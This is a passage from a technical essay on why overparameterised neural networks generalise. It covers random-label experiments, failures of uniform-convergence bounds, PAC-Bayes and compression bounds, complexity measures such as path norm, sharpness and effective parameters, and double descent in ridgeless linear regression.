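To prove this, we use $d$ weights to project the inputs onto a line so that each becomes a different number, then sort these numbers. We give the network $n$ hidden units, each of which outputs zero until the number passes a threshold, and place one threshold just below each example. The lowest example activates only the first unit, so we can set that unit's output weight to produce the right label. The next example activates the first two units, so we set the second output weight to correct the remaining error. Continuing in this way fits every label. The same construction would fit random labels equally well, so such a fit has little to do with learning.

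A theorem shows that capacity limits the gap, but a larger gap doesn't always mean worse predictions. Model A in the previous section had a larger gap than model B but made half as many mistakes. A larger gap does mean worse predictions when models fit their training data equally well. Large networks often all reach zero training error, so this weakness in the argument matters less for them.

The remaining claim is that the actual gap is near the limit. An upper limit on the gap can be correct and still be far above every gap that occurs in practice. Neal quotes a textbook by Abu-Mostafa and coauthors, who grant that the bound is loose but argue that it tends to be equally loose for different models, so it can still rank them. This position is reasonable, and an experiment can test it.

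### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the classical argument by training networks on true and random labels, changing only the labels and keeping each network's optimiser and learning rates the same. The small Inception network memorised its whole training set with random labels, and the other designs did nearly as well. The networks in the table used neither weight decay nor data augmentation, and all reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

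| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Gap, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 50.5% | 49.5 points |
| Small AlexNet, an older image-recognition design | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 76.1% | 23.9 points |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 14.2 points |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 47.6 points |

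Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could also fit images of random pixels, and did so faster than they fitted real photographs with random labels. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels without retuning. It still learned 91.2% with dropout and weight decay.

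The group also randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks were evidently memorising the wrong labels while still learning from the correct ones.

These results are damaging to any bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples. Such a bound has the same value for true labels as for random ones. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 points, so a valid bound must be at least that large, whereas its gap on the true labels was 14 points. The VC bound is of this kind. So is the bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels $s_i$ of $+1$ and $-1$:

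$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f(x_i)\right]$$

This nearly describes the experiment. For functions with values between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any random labels has a complexity of 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

The relative defence is also weak. All four networks can memorise almost all of the training set, so measures of how much a network can memorise cannot distinguish them, yet their gaps between training and test accuracy on the true labels range from 14 to almost 50 points. The gaps don't follow the parameter counts either. Because those counts differ by less than half while the designs differ greatly, the table doesn't show what happens when a single design grows. It does show that the kind of network matters much more here than a few hundred thousand weights.

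The small AlexNet, however, did not converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. The ability to memorise therefore depends on the training pipeline, and a pipeline can fail to memorise even when the model class is able to.

### Where uniform convergence fails

VC and Rademacher bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning they limit the difference between training and population error for every function in a class at once, including functions that training never selects. After 2016, theorists tried to tighten these bounds by shrinking the class to the networks that gradient descent finds, usually based on the size of the trained weights.

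Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these refined bounds grow with more training data even as test error falls. They trained five-layer perceptrons on handwritten digits, using one example per step, and varied the number of training examples $n$. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two prominent weight-based bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the weights moved further from their starting values with more data. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

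They then built a case in which no bound of this type can work, even when it covers only the functions that training selects. Each input has a few informative values and a very large number of pure noise values. After one gradient step, a linear classifier has learned the true signal and also a trace of the noise in every training example. If we multiply the classifier's output by the correct label, a positive number means a correct answer. On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the memorised noise about 32. On a new example, the signal still contributes 4, but the memorised noise contributes about 0 because it has almost nothing in common with the new noise. The classifier therefore gets nearly all new examples right.

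If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the contributions become 4 and −32, so the classifier gets the entire set wrong. Noise is equally likely to have either sign, so this reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of datasets, but it has to hold on all the others for every classifier that training might select. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, so the bound cannot exclude them all. The bound on the gap therefore has to be almost 1, even though the true error is almost 0.

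Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different radius. Its test error fell as the training set grew, but it misclassified every point in a dataset they made by moving each training point to the other sphere. They suggest that large networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities near the training examples.

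They also say that the result applies only to two-sided bounds, which also restrict how far training error may lie above population error, and that it leaves open whether uniform convergence could succeed when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Still, the linear example shows that a vacuous bound is no evidence of overfitting, because the classifier in that example has a vacuous bound and makes almost no errors on new data.

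### Measuring weights instead of counting them

Researchers had questioned whether the number of weights was the right measure of complexity before the random-label experiments. In the late 1990s, Peter Bartlett proved a generalization bound for multilayer perceptrons that depends on the total size of the weights entering each unit, not on the number of units. When a unit's weights are small, its output changes only gradually as its input changes. A network of such units therefore cannot produce confident, opposite outputs for very similar inputs, however many units it has.

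Bartlett's result was for units with a smooth, S-shaped response. Zhang and colleagues note that it does not cover the networks they trained, whose units replace negative numbers with zero. They also give a reason to doubt that small weights are the whole explanation. In an interpolating linear method for recognising digits, better preprocessing cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution, a measure of the size of its weights, rose from about 220 to 390.

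Later measures of weight size are sensitive to training details that hardly affect predictions. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer network on small pictures of clothing and tracked the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network. Switching to another standard optimiser at the same learning rate changed the path norm from roughly 100,000, on the smallest training sets, to about 0.1. Reducing the learning rate tenfold raised it back above 100,000. The test error was similar throughout, so the path norm is unlikely to determine it.

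### Counting bits instead of functions

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are a stronger reply. They start by giving every function $f$ a share $P(f)$ of a total of 1, before anyone has seen the data. For any single function fixed in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that its population error exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Allow each function a chance of failure equal to $\delta P(f)$ and solve for $t$. The chances add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function satisfies

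$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound for a function $f$ now depends on that function's share $P(f)$ instead of the size of the class, so the class can be as large as we like. A natural choice is to give larger shares to functions with shorter descriptions, so that a function we can store in $C$ bits has $\ln(1/P(f))$ of roughly $C \ln 2$.

With 50,000 examples again, storing each of the small Inception network's 1,649,402 parameters in the usual 32 bits makes the square root about 19, so the bound is vacuous. It stops being vacuous only if we can compress the trained network to less than about 18 kilobytes without changing its predictions. If we could compress it to 1,000 bits, the square root would be about 0.08.

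Unlike the VC bound, this bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that has memorised them must contain that information, so its description can't be much shorter than that, and the square root is at least 1.07. True labels are partly predictable from the photographs, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter description.

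PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a distribution $Q$ over functions, replacing $\ln(1/P(f))$ with the divergence $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, the weights don't need to be specified precisely, so it takes fewer bits to describe them. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a perceptron with randomised weights trained on handwritten digits, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts.

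Wilson argues from these results that understanding deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. A model should be able to represent almost anything, in this view, but should prefer simple functions among those that fit, a preference that Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. The illustration is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

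If the data lie on a line, a polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers fits a line, because the higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are complicated, it uses the higher powers. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalised one and a polynomial of degree 2, on three problems and with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial was as good as the others or better every time.

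Zhang and Wilson disagree less about the classical argument than their titles suggest, since both reject the step from a large number of parameters to a large gap between training and test error. They differ on whether existing theory explains why networks do well. Wilson's logic is convincing, because compression bounds do treat memorising and learning differently, but the account of the cause is weaker. The bounds apply to a network that has been compressed, and they don't explain why gradient descent should find compressible networks. Wilson offers evidence that larger networks favour simpler solutions but calls the reason an open question.

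Zhang and Louis tested a widely used PAC-Bayes measure on three image datasets of very different difficulty and found almost the same value on each. Another bound, based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data, did follow the difficulty of the task. Their objection therefore applies to particular measures, not to the general approach.

### How close the recent bounds come

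Wilson cites a 2022 bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of parameters that sorts the same kind of photographs into ten categories. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) wanted bounds for networks as people train them in practice, without compression or randomised weights. They train a second, simpler model that has a good bound, then measure how often the two models disagree on held-out photographs, which need no labels. The original network's error is at most the simpler model's error plus the rate of disagreement.

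For an 18-layer network with a test error of 5.84%, the best of these bounds was 17.36%, a PAC-Bayes version was 28.13%, and a compression version was 35.06%, all at 99% confidence. A bound based on the size of the weights was about $4 \times 10^{21}$ percent.

The good results depend heavily on held-out data. The 17.36% bound uses a second model trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so its calculation doesn't involve complexity. In the compression version, half the training data was used to prepare the second model before the stage of training that the bound covers, and that stage improved the model only slightly, if at all. An ordinary test set gives a much tighter bound than any of these. With 584 errors on 10,000 new photographs, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 6.4% at the same confidence.

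For language models, theorists have found non-vacuous bounds at much larger sizes. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. In the paper's worked example, the training loss is about 2 per token, and the bound allows the loss on new tokens to be at most 1.8 higher. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. The bound becomes tighter as models grow, the reverse of what the classical argument predicts. However, it covers only new tokens that follow contexts in the training text and gives no guarantee for entirely new documents.

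*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives an upper bound on a language model's loss by counting the features active inside the model instead of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.84 bits per token. Guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits and the measured loss was 7.37, so the bound is only just informative. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43.

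The closest match comes from a narrower problem, fine-tuning a language model with four billion parameters on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained the model in the usual way, then taught a second copy to imitate it while changing only a small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The accuracy guaranteed by their bound was within 6 to 11 points of the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the model before fine-tuning.

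The bound treats the original four billion parameters as fixed beforehand, so only the fine-tuning counts towards the description length. It therefore limits how much overfitting the fine-tuning can have caused, but not how much the original training did. It also holds only if the original model had not already learned from the same questions, many of which come from public datasets. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with an ordinary method, which adjusted many more parameters, the bound was vacuous.

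## Ways of measuring how complex a model is

The number of weights in a neural network poorly predicts how far its test error will exceed its training error, so researchers have proposed dozens of other measures of complexity. Because these measures describe different things, anyone who claims that complex models overfit has to say which measure they mean.

Measures of complexity differ mainly in whether they describe the range of functions a model class can produce or the one function that training selects. A network with a billion weights outputs a constant if all the weights are zero, so a very flexible class can still yield the simplest possible function. In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) compare two models that fit a curve by kernel regression, where a length scale sets how far the influence of each training example reaches. The model with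 the shorter length scale can produce more irregular curves, so its class is more complex. But they also regularise it more heavily, and the curve it produces is simpler than the other model's.

### Parameters, raw and effective

The parameter count can be calculated from the model's design before training. It describes the model class, but only roughly, as the linear regression with duplicated inputs showed. It also doesn't distinguish between changes that have different effects. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the examples into groups called leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. Giving the trees more leaves and averaging more trees both add parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) varied the two separately and found that more leaves could raise the test error, while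 more trees did not.

The effective number of parameters, which the previous section calculated from covariances, describes the fitted function. For any method that predicts with fixed weights on the training labels, $\hat y = Hy$, it is the trace of the smoothing matrix $H$, the sum of the weights that the examples' own labels have in their predictions:

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \text{tr}(H) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H_{ii}$$

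The measure works even for $k$-nearest-neighbour regression, which has no coefficients to count. Each training example is one of its own $k$ nearest neighbours, so its label gets a weight of $1/k$ in its prediction. All $n$ diagonal entries are therefore $1/k$, and the trace is $n/k$. With 1,000 examples, the model has 1,000 effective parameters when $k = 1$ and 100 when $k = 10$.

A neural network's predictions depend nonlinearly on the training labels, so there is no fixed matrix $H$ and the effective number of parameters has to be estimated, for instance by retraining on slightly altered labels. A more serious problem is that every interpolating model has exactly $n$ effective parameters, so the trace cannot distinguish a network that predicts well between its training examples from one that predicts erratically there.

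### Effective parameters at new inputs

Curth and colleagues therefore examine the weights at inputs that the model did not train on. Suppose the prediction at $x$ is $\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$ and there are $m$ new inputs $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$. Their measure is

$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x'_j)^2$$

The inner sum is 1 if the prediction copies a single label and $1/k$ if it averages $k$ labels equally, so for $k$ nearest neighbours the answer is again $n/k$. For other methods the two counts can differ. In a forest of ten trees, each split until every leaf holds one training example, all ten trees return a training input's own label, so the trace is $n$. At a new input, the ten trees may return the labels of ten different training examples. If so, each label has a weight of 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the forest has $n/10$ effective parameters.

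Curth and colleagues applied the measure to trees, boosting and linear regression, and left deep networks to later work. The measure is approximate for trees because their splits depend on the labels.

Allerbo and Schön object that such measures are linked to generalisation error by construction. If the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights do not depend on them, the expected squared error at new inputs is

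$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{n}\right)$$

This is the earlier test-error formula for polynomials without misfit, with $p_{\text{test}}$ in place of $p$. They make the same objection to a measure Patil, Du and Tibshirani proposed in 2024, which starts from the difference between test and training error. An interpolating model has zero training error, so for such a model that measure is the test error on another scale.

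The objection is partly right about $p_{\text{test}}$, which is the variance term of the bias-variance decomposition in different units. A plot of test error against $p_{\text{test}}$ therefore has part of the test error on both axes. But real labels contain a signal, so test error also includes squared bias, which $p_{\text{test}}$ ignores. For example, averaging all $n$ labels gives the lowest $p_{\text{test}}$ a weighted average can have, 1, but usually predicts terribly. The overlap between the axes still weakens the claim of Curth and colleagues that double descent, a second fall in test error as models grow, disappears once one measures complexity properly.

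### How many examples a network can fit

One can also find out directly how much data a training procedure can fit. Nakkiran and coauthors defined the effective model complexity of a procedure $T$ on a data source $D$ as the largest sample on which $T$ still reaches a training error of about zero:

$$\text{EMC}(T, D) = \max\big\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}\big[\hat R(T(S))\big] \le \varepsilon \,\big\}$$

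The number of examples a network can fit depends on the optimiser, the regularisation and the labels, so it describes a training pipeline on a particular kind of data. Measuring it takes many training runs. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) trained each network on a small sample. If it classified every example correctly, they retrained it from new random weights on a larger sample. If it failed, they tried three more times. They also checked that the loss had stopped falling and that training had reached a minimum, to avoid counting a run stopped too early as a failure. The experiments took about 3,000 hours of GPU time.

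With ordinary optimisers, the networks often fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. The main experiments used 20 million synthetic photographs in ten categories. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, fitted more examples per parameter than multilayer perceptrons or vision transformers (which process a picture as a sequence of patches). With the true labels, convolutional networks could fit more photographs than they had parameters, but perceptrons could not. All the networks fitted fewer examples when the labels were random, but convolutional networks still fitted the most, so their advantage does not come only from recognising real objects. For each parameter added, extra layers increased the number of examples a network could fit by more than wider layers did.

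When the labels were correct, stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, fitted more data than gradient descent on the full training set, and about as much as Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser. Many researchers regard the randomness of small batches as a form of regularisation, which might be expected to reduce the amount of data fitted. With random labels, stochastic gradient descent and Shampoo lost this advantage. Weight decay reduced capacity, as intended.

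Networks may use their parameters inefficiently. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues gave a convolutional network four times as many parameters and stored each in 8 bits instead of 32. The network fitted one randomly labelled example for every four parameters, or one for every 32 bits.

A network with more parameters than training examples may still be too small for gradient descent to fit those examples exactly. Zhang and colleagues proved that some choice of $2n + d$ weights can fit any $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, but gradient descent may not find those weights. Their random-label experiments are consistent with this, because the networks that fit the random labels had more than 20 parameters per photograph.

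Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that capacity can help to predict generalisation. They calculated the percentage by which a network's capacity rose when true labels replaced random ones. Networks with a larger increase tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for perceptrons. Part of this relationship probably arises because a network that already classifies new photographs correctly needs to change very little to fit them, so good generalisation itself raises the capacity on true labels.

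### Weight size, flatness and description length

Computing the weight norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, requires only the trained weights, but the norm can change greatly while the network's function stays the same. In a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction the same. If a path through the network has two weights of 1, they become 10 and 0.1, and the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01.

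The path norm avoids this problem by multiplying the weights along each path before squaring and adding, since 10 × 0.1 is still 1. But Zhang and Louis found that it can drift within a single run, in addition to the jumps between optimisers described earlier. With Adam, a common optimiser, it rose about a hundredfold during training and was still rising after the network had fitted every example. With another optimiser, it slowly fell over the same stage. When they mislabelled some of the training data, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the relationship between the path norm and the share of wrong labels.

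Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, often improves predictions. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that this does not make the weight norm a reliable predictor of generalization, because the penalty may help one network in one setting even if networks with smaller weights do not generally predict better. They also test a function norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs and is the same for any two sets of weights that produce the same function.

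Flatness measures describe how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. A solution is flat if the loss barely rises and sharp if it rises steeply. These measures are usually computed from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. Computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation for large networks, and *Flatness After All?* (2025) approximates it with the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives. Rescaling the layers also changes the curvature, so recent measures make the perturbation of each weight proportional to that weight's size.

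Effective dimensionality counts the directions in which the loss curves appreciably:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a cut-off that the researcher chooses. With $\alpha = 1$, a three-parameter model with curvatures of 100, 100 and 0.01 has about 1.99 effective dimensions. Wilson plots the measure for an image network and for a linear model. In both, it follows the test error closely as models that already fit their data grow. Curth and colleagues say that in linear regression the measure does not fall once there are more coefficients than examples, even where the test error does. The cut-off may explain the disagreement. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the formula counts the nonzero curvatures, and an interpolating linear model normally has $n$ of them however many coefficients it has.

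Description length, which the compression bounds use, is ideally the length of the shortest program that reproduces the trained function. No general method can find that program, so Wilson suggests compressing the stored network and measuring the file size. For a file of $C$ bits, the $C\ln 2$ in the compression bounds then needs a small extra term, $2\ln C$, to account for stating how long the description is. For 1,000 bits, the first term is 693 and the extra term is 14. The file size can be larger than the true description length but not smaller, so a large file may mean a complicated function or a poor compression method.

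### Similarity between features

Allerbo and Schön wanted a measure of the model class that applies to networks, trees and nearest neighbours alike. They start from the feature vector $\varphi(x)$, the list of numbers that a model derives from an input and combines to make its prediction. If two inputs have nearly parallel feature vectors, the model cannot easily give them unrelated predictions. If the vectors are perpendicular, the model can adjust one prediction without affecting the other. Feature-similarity complexity is one minus the expected squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs:

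$$\text{FC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(x)^\top \varphi(x')}{\|\varphi(x)\|\,\|\varphi(x')\|}\right)^2\right]$$

For example, a straight-line model has the features $(1, x)$. The inputs 1 and 2 give the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2), whose squared cosine is 0.9, so this pair contributes $1 - 0.9 = 0.10$. In the version of polynomial regression that Allerbo and Schön analyse, the squared cosine for the same pair is $0.9^p$ at degree $p$, so the pair contributes 0.41 at degree 5 and 0.86 at degree 19.

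For nearest neighbours, the similarity between two training examples is 1 if one is among the other's $k$ nearest and 0 otherwise. Each example counts as its own neighbour, so of the $n - 1$ others, $k - 1$ are neighbours, and the complexity is

$$1 - \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

This equals 1 for a single neighbour and 0 when $k = n$ and the model predicts the same average everywhere. The effective number of parameters puts the models in the same order but spaces them very differently:

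| Neighbours, out of 1,000 examples | Effective parameters, as a share of $n$ | Feature-similarity complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.901 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |

Increasing the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour model from one to ten removes 90% of the noise variance from its predictions. The effective number of parameters also falls by 90%, but feature-similarity complexity falls by less than 1%. The effective number is therefore a better measure of how much noise a model will fit, although feature-similarity complexity is a reasonable description of flexibility.

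For a neural network, the features are the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. These slopes change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the complexity over the training run, giving more weight to steps that reduced the loss more. The measure therefore depends on the optimiser and the starting weights, and no longer describes the model class alone. In their small networks trained on 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs, the complexity eventually fell as they added hidden units. The measure also rises with the number and spread of the input variables, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. Regularisation has no effect on the measure if the features are fixed.

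### Do the measures predict generalisation?

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested over 40 complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Their main analysis uses 2,187 networks, one for each combination of three values for seven hyperparameters. They trained the networks to about the same training loss because differences in loss would help predict the generalization gap.

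They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks two at a time. It is 1 if the network with the higher complexity always has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller one, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. A measure can score well overall by tracking only one influential hyperparameter. For example, a measure that depended on each network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also calculated the correlation among networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, then averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters, which reduces that measure's score to 0.11.

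| Measure | Varying depth | Varying width | All networks | Average over seven hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Weight norm | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Deeper networks had more parameters but usually smaller generalization gaps, the reverse of the classical prediction. Sharpness predicted the gaps best, while the bound based on spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input, did worse than guessing. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true gaps and ranked the networks by the results. This ranking scored 0.49 on the average over hyperparameters, slightly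 below sharpness, but 0.71 over all networks.

A measure can predict the generalization gap well on average and still be consistently wrong about the effect of a particular change of settings. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) tested 24 of these measures in more than 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in one respect, such as depth or training set size. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds and discarded comparisons in which the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Each measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of settings.

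Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. They were much worse at predicting the effect of depth, and many failed in most of the comparisons. Width was difficult to test because widening these networks hardly changed how well they generalised, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after filtering out differences that could be due to chance.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested measures as general theories of generalisation, which a single failure is enough to refute. That standard is harsh for a measure that only has to be useful within one study, and some measures were right in most settings. Even a reliable measure does not necessarily cause good generalisation. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles its norm but changes none of its classifications, so any correlation between the norm and the error comes from how the weights were trained.

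More recent results are better, partly because the test is easier. Cheng and colleagues paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures. They predict that one network has a smaller gap than another only if it is both less sharp and less complex, and they make no prediction when the two measures disagree. Sharpness worked much better when it was measured with large perturbations. In an 18-layer network without normalisation layers, pairing the weight norm with sharpness for tiny perturbations gave wrong predictions 49.5% of the time. With random changes about half the size of each weight, the error rate fell to 3.4%.

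The choice of complexity measure mattered most when different kinds of network were pooled. In a mixture of architectures and optimisers, large-perturbation sharpness was wrong 27% of the time when paired with the weight norm and 6.6% of the time when paired with the function norm. For one wide network without normalisation layers, every pair of measures was wrong at least 27% of the time.

The function norm's success calls for caution because Cheng and colleagues define the gap by loss. Large outputs make a classifier confident, so its mistakes add more to the loss. The function norm may therefore predict overconfidence more than it predicts how many examples a network will misclassify.

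### What can go on the complexity axis

A study of one model class should normally plot its results against a setting that the experimenter controls, such as width, depth or the number of neighbours, and change one setting at a time. Others can then check a claim such as "test error rises with width at a fixed depth", whether or not width is a good measure of complexity. The parameter count can label the horizontal axis if only one setting changes along it. To establish how close networks are to interpolation, a study should measure their training error, or their capacity on the same kind of data, because the ratio of parameters to examples can be badly misleading.

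Norms, flatness, $p_{\text{test}}$ and file size are outcomes of training, so an experimenter cannot set them directly. Noisier labels may change both the measure and the test error. These measures are worth reporting beside the errors as possible explanations, provided the study checks whether the measure already contains part of the error it is supposed to explain.

Comparing networks with boosted trees is harder, because a weight and a leaf are not equivalent units. Feature-similarity complexity applies to both, but nobody has shown that equal values mean an equal tendency to overfit. The comparison doesn't need a shared measure of complexity, because the study can vary each class over its own range of settings and compare how often the final models have a substantial excess error over their own references.

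## What happens to test error as a model grows

Suppose a researcher trains the same kind of network at many widths, training each one until its loss stops falling. The test error often falls at first, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the width at which the network can first fit every training example), and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. The claim that larger models overfit more can therefore be true over one range of sizes and false over the next. The same pattern appears in linear regression, where one can calculate the whole curve.

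### The curve in linear regression

Suppose a training set has $n$ examples with $p$ isotropic features, which here means that the features are independent and each has variance 1. The labels are $y = x^\top\beta + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The signal strength $r^2$ is the sum of the squared true coefficients, and $g$ is the ratio $p/n$.

Least squares has one solution when there are fewer features than examples. When there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training labels exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest norm. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the same solution, because each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients, and the solution with the smallest norm is the only exact fit that is such a sum.

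Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the amount by which the population error exceeds the noise floor when $n$ and $p$ are both large:

$$R - \sigma^2 \approx \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g < 1 \\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & g > 1 \end{cases}$$

The term with $r^2$ is squared bias and the terms with $\sigma^2$ are variance. For $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$, the formula gives:

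| $g = p/n$ | Squared bias | Variance | Error above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

A model that always predicted zero would have a test error of 5. Close to the threshold, the regression's error is about twice that.

The bias comes from having too few examples to determine all the coefficients. The fitted coefficients are a weighted sum of the $n$ training inputs, so they can capture only the part of $\beta$ that lies in the $n$-dimensional space spanned by those inputs. On average, a random space of that size contains a share $n/p$ of the squared length $r^2$ of $\beta$. The fit misses the rest, $r^2(1 - n/p)$.

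The variance comes from the label noise, and its peak at $g = 1$ is easiest to see with a single training example and normally distributed features. With one feature, the fitted coefficient is $y/x$, so label noise $\epsilon$ changes it by $\epsilon/x$. This change is very large when $x$ is close to zero, and its expected square is infinite. With $p$ features, the smallest-norm solution spreads the noise over all of them, so the noise has a large effect only when they are all close to zero at once, which becomes less likely as $p$ grows. The expected squared error from the noise is then $\sigma^2/(p-2)$, which is $\sigma^2$ for three features and $0.125\sigma^2$ for ten.

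With many examples, the same thing happens along directions in the space of features. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the training inputs along direction $j$. The total variance of the predictions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j > 0} \frac{1}{\lambda_j}$$

When the inputs hardly vary along some direction, fitting even a little noise there requires a very large coefficient. For large $n$ and $p$, the smallest nonzero $\lambda_j$ is about $(1-\sqrt g)^2$. It falls from 0.086 at $g = 0.5$ to 0.003 at 0.9 and 0.002 at 1.1, then rises to 0.17 at 2 and 4.7 at 10. At the threshold, $g = 1$, the data barely determine the coefficients and the variance has no upper limit.

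The formula also shows how more data can increase test error. With 100 features, the error above the floor is 3.5 for 50 examples, 9.5 for 90, and 1 for 200. Going from 50 to 90 examples nearly triples this error because it moves the model towards its threshold.

In this example, the large models never do as well as the small ones. Past the threshold, the error falls to a minimum of about 3.5 near $g = 1.8$, then climbs towards 5 as bias becomes the main source of error. Hastie and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the data. If the regression leaves out some relevant features, adding features also reduces the misfit, and the lowest error can lie beyond the threshold. If each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, every extra feature adds information about those variables, and the error can keep falling however many features are added. They consider this last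 case the closest to neural networks. The theory applies best to very wide networks whose weights barely change in training, because these behave like linear models with random features. Ordinary networks learn their features, which the theory does not account for.

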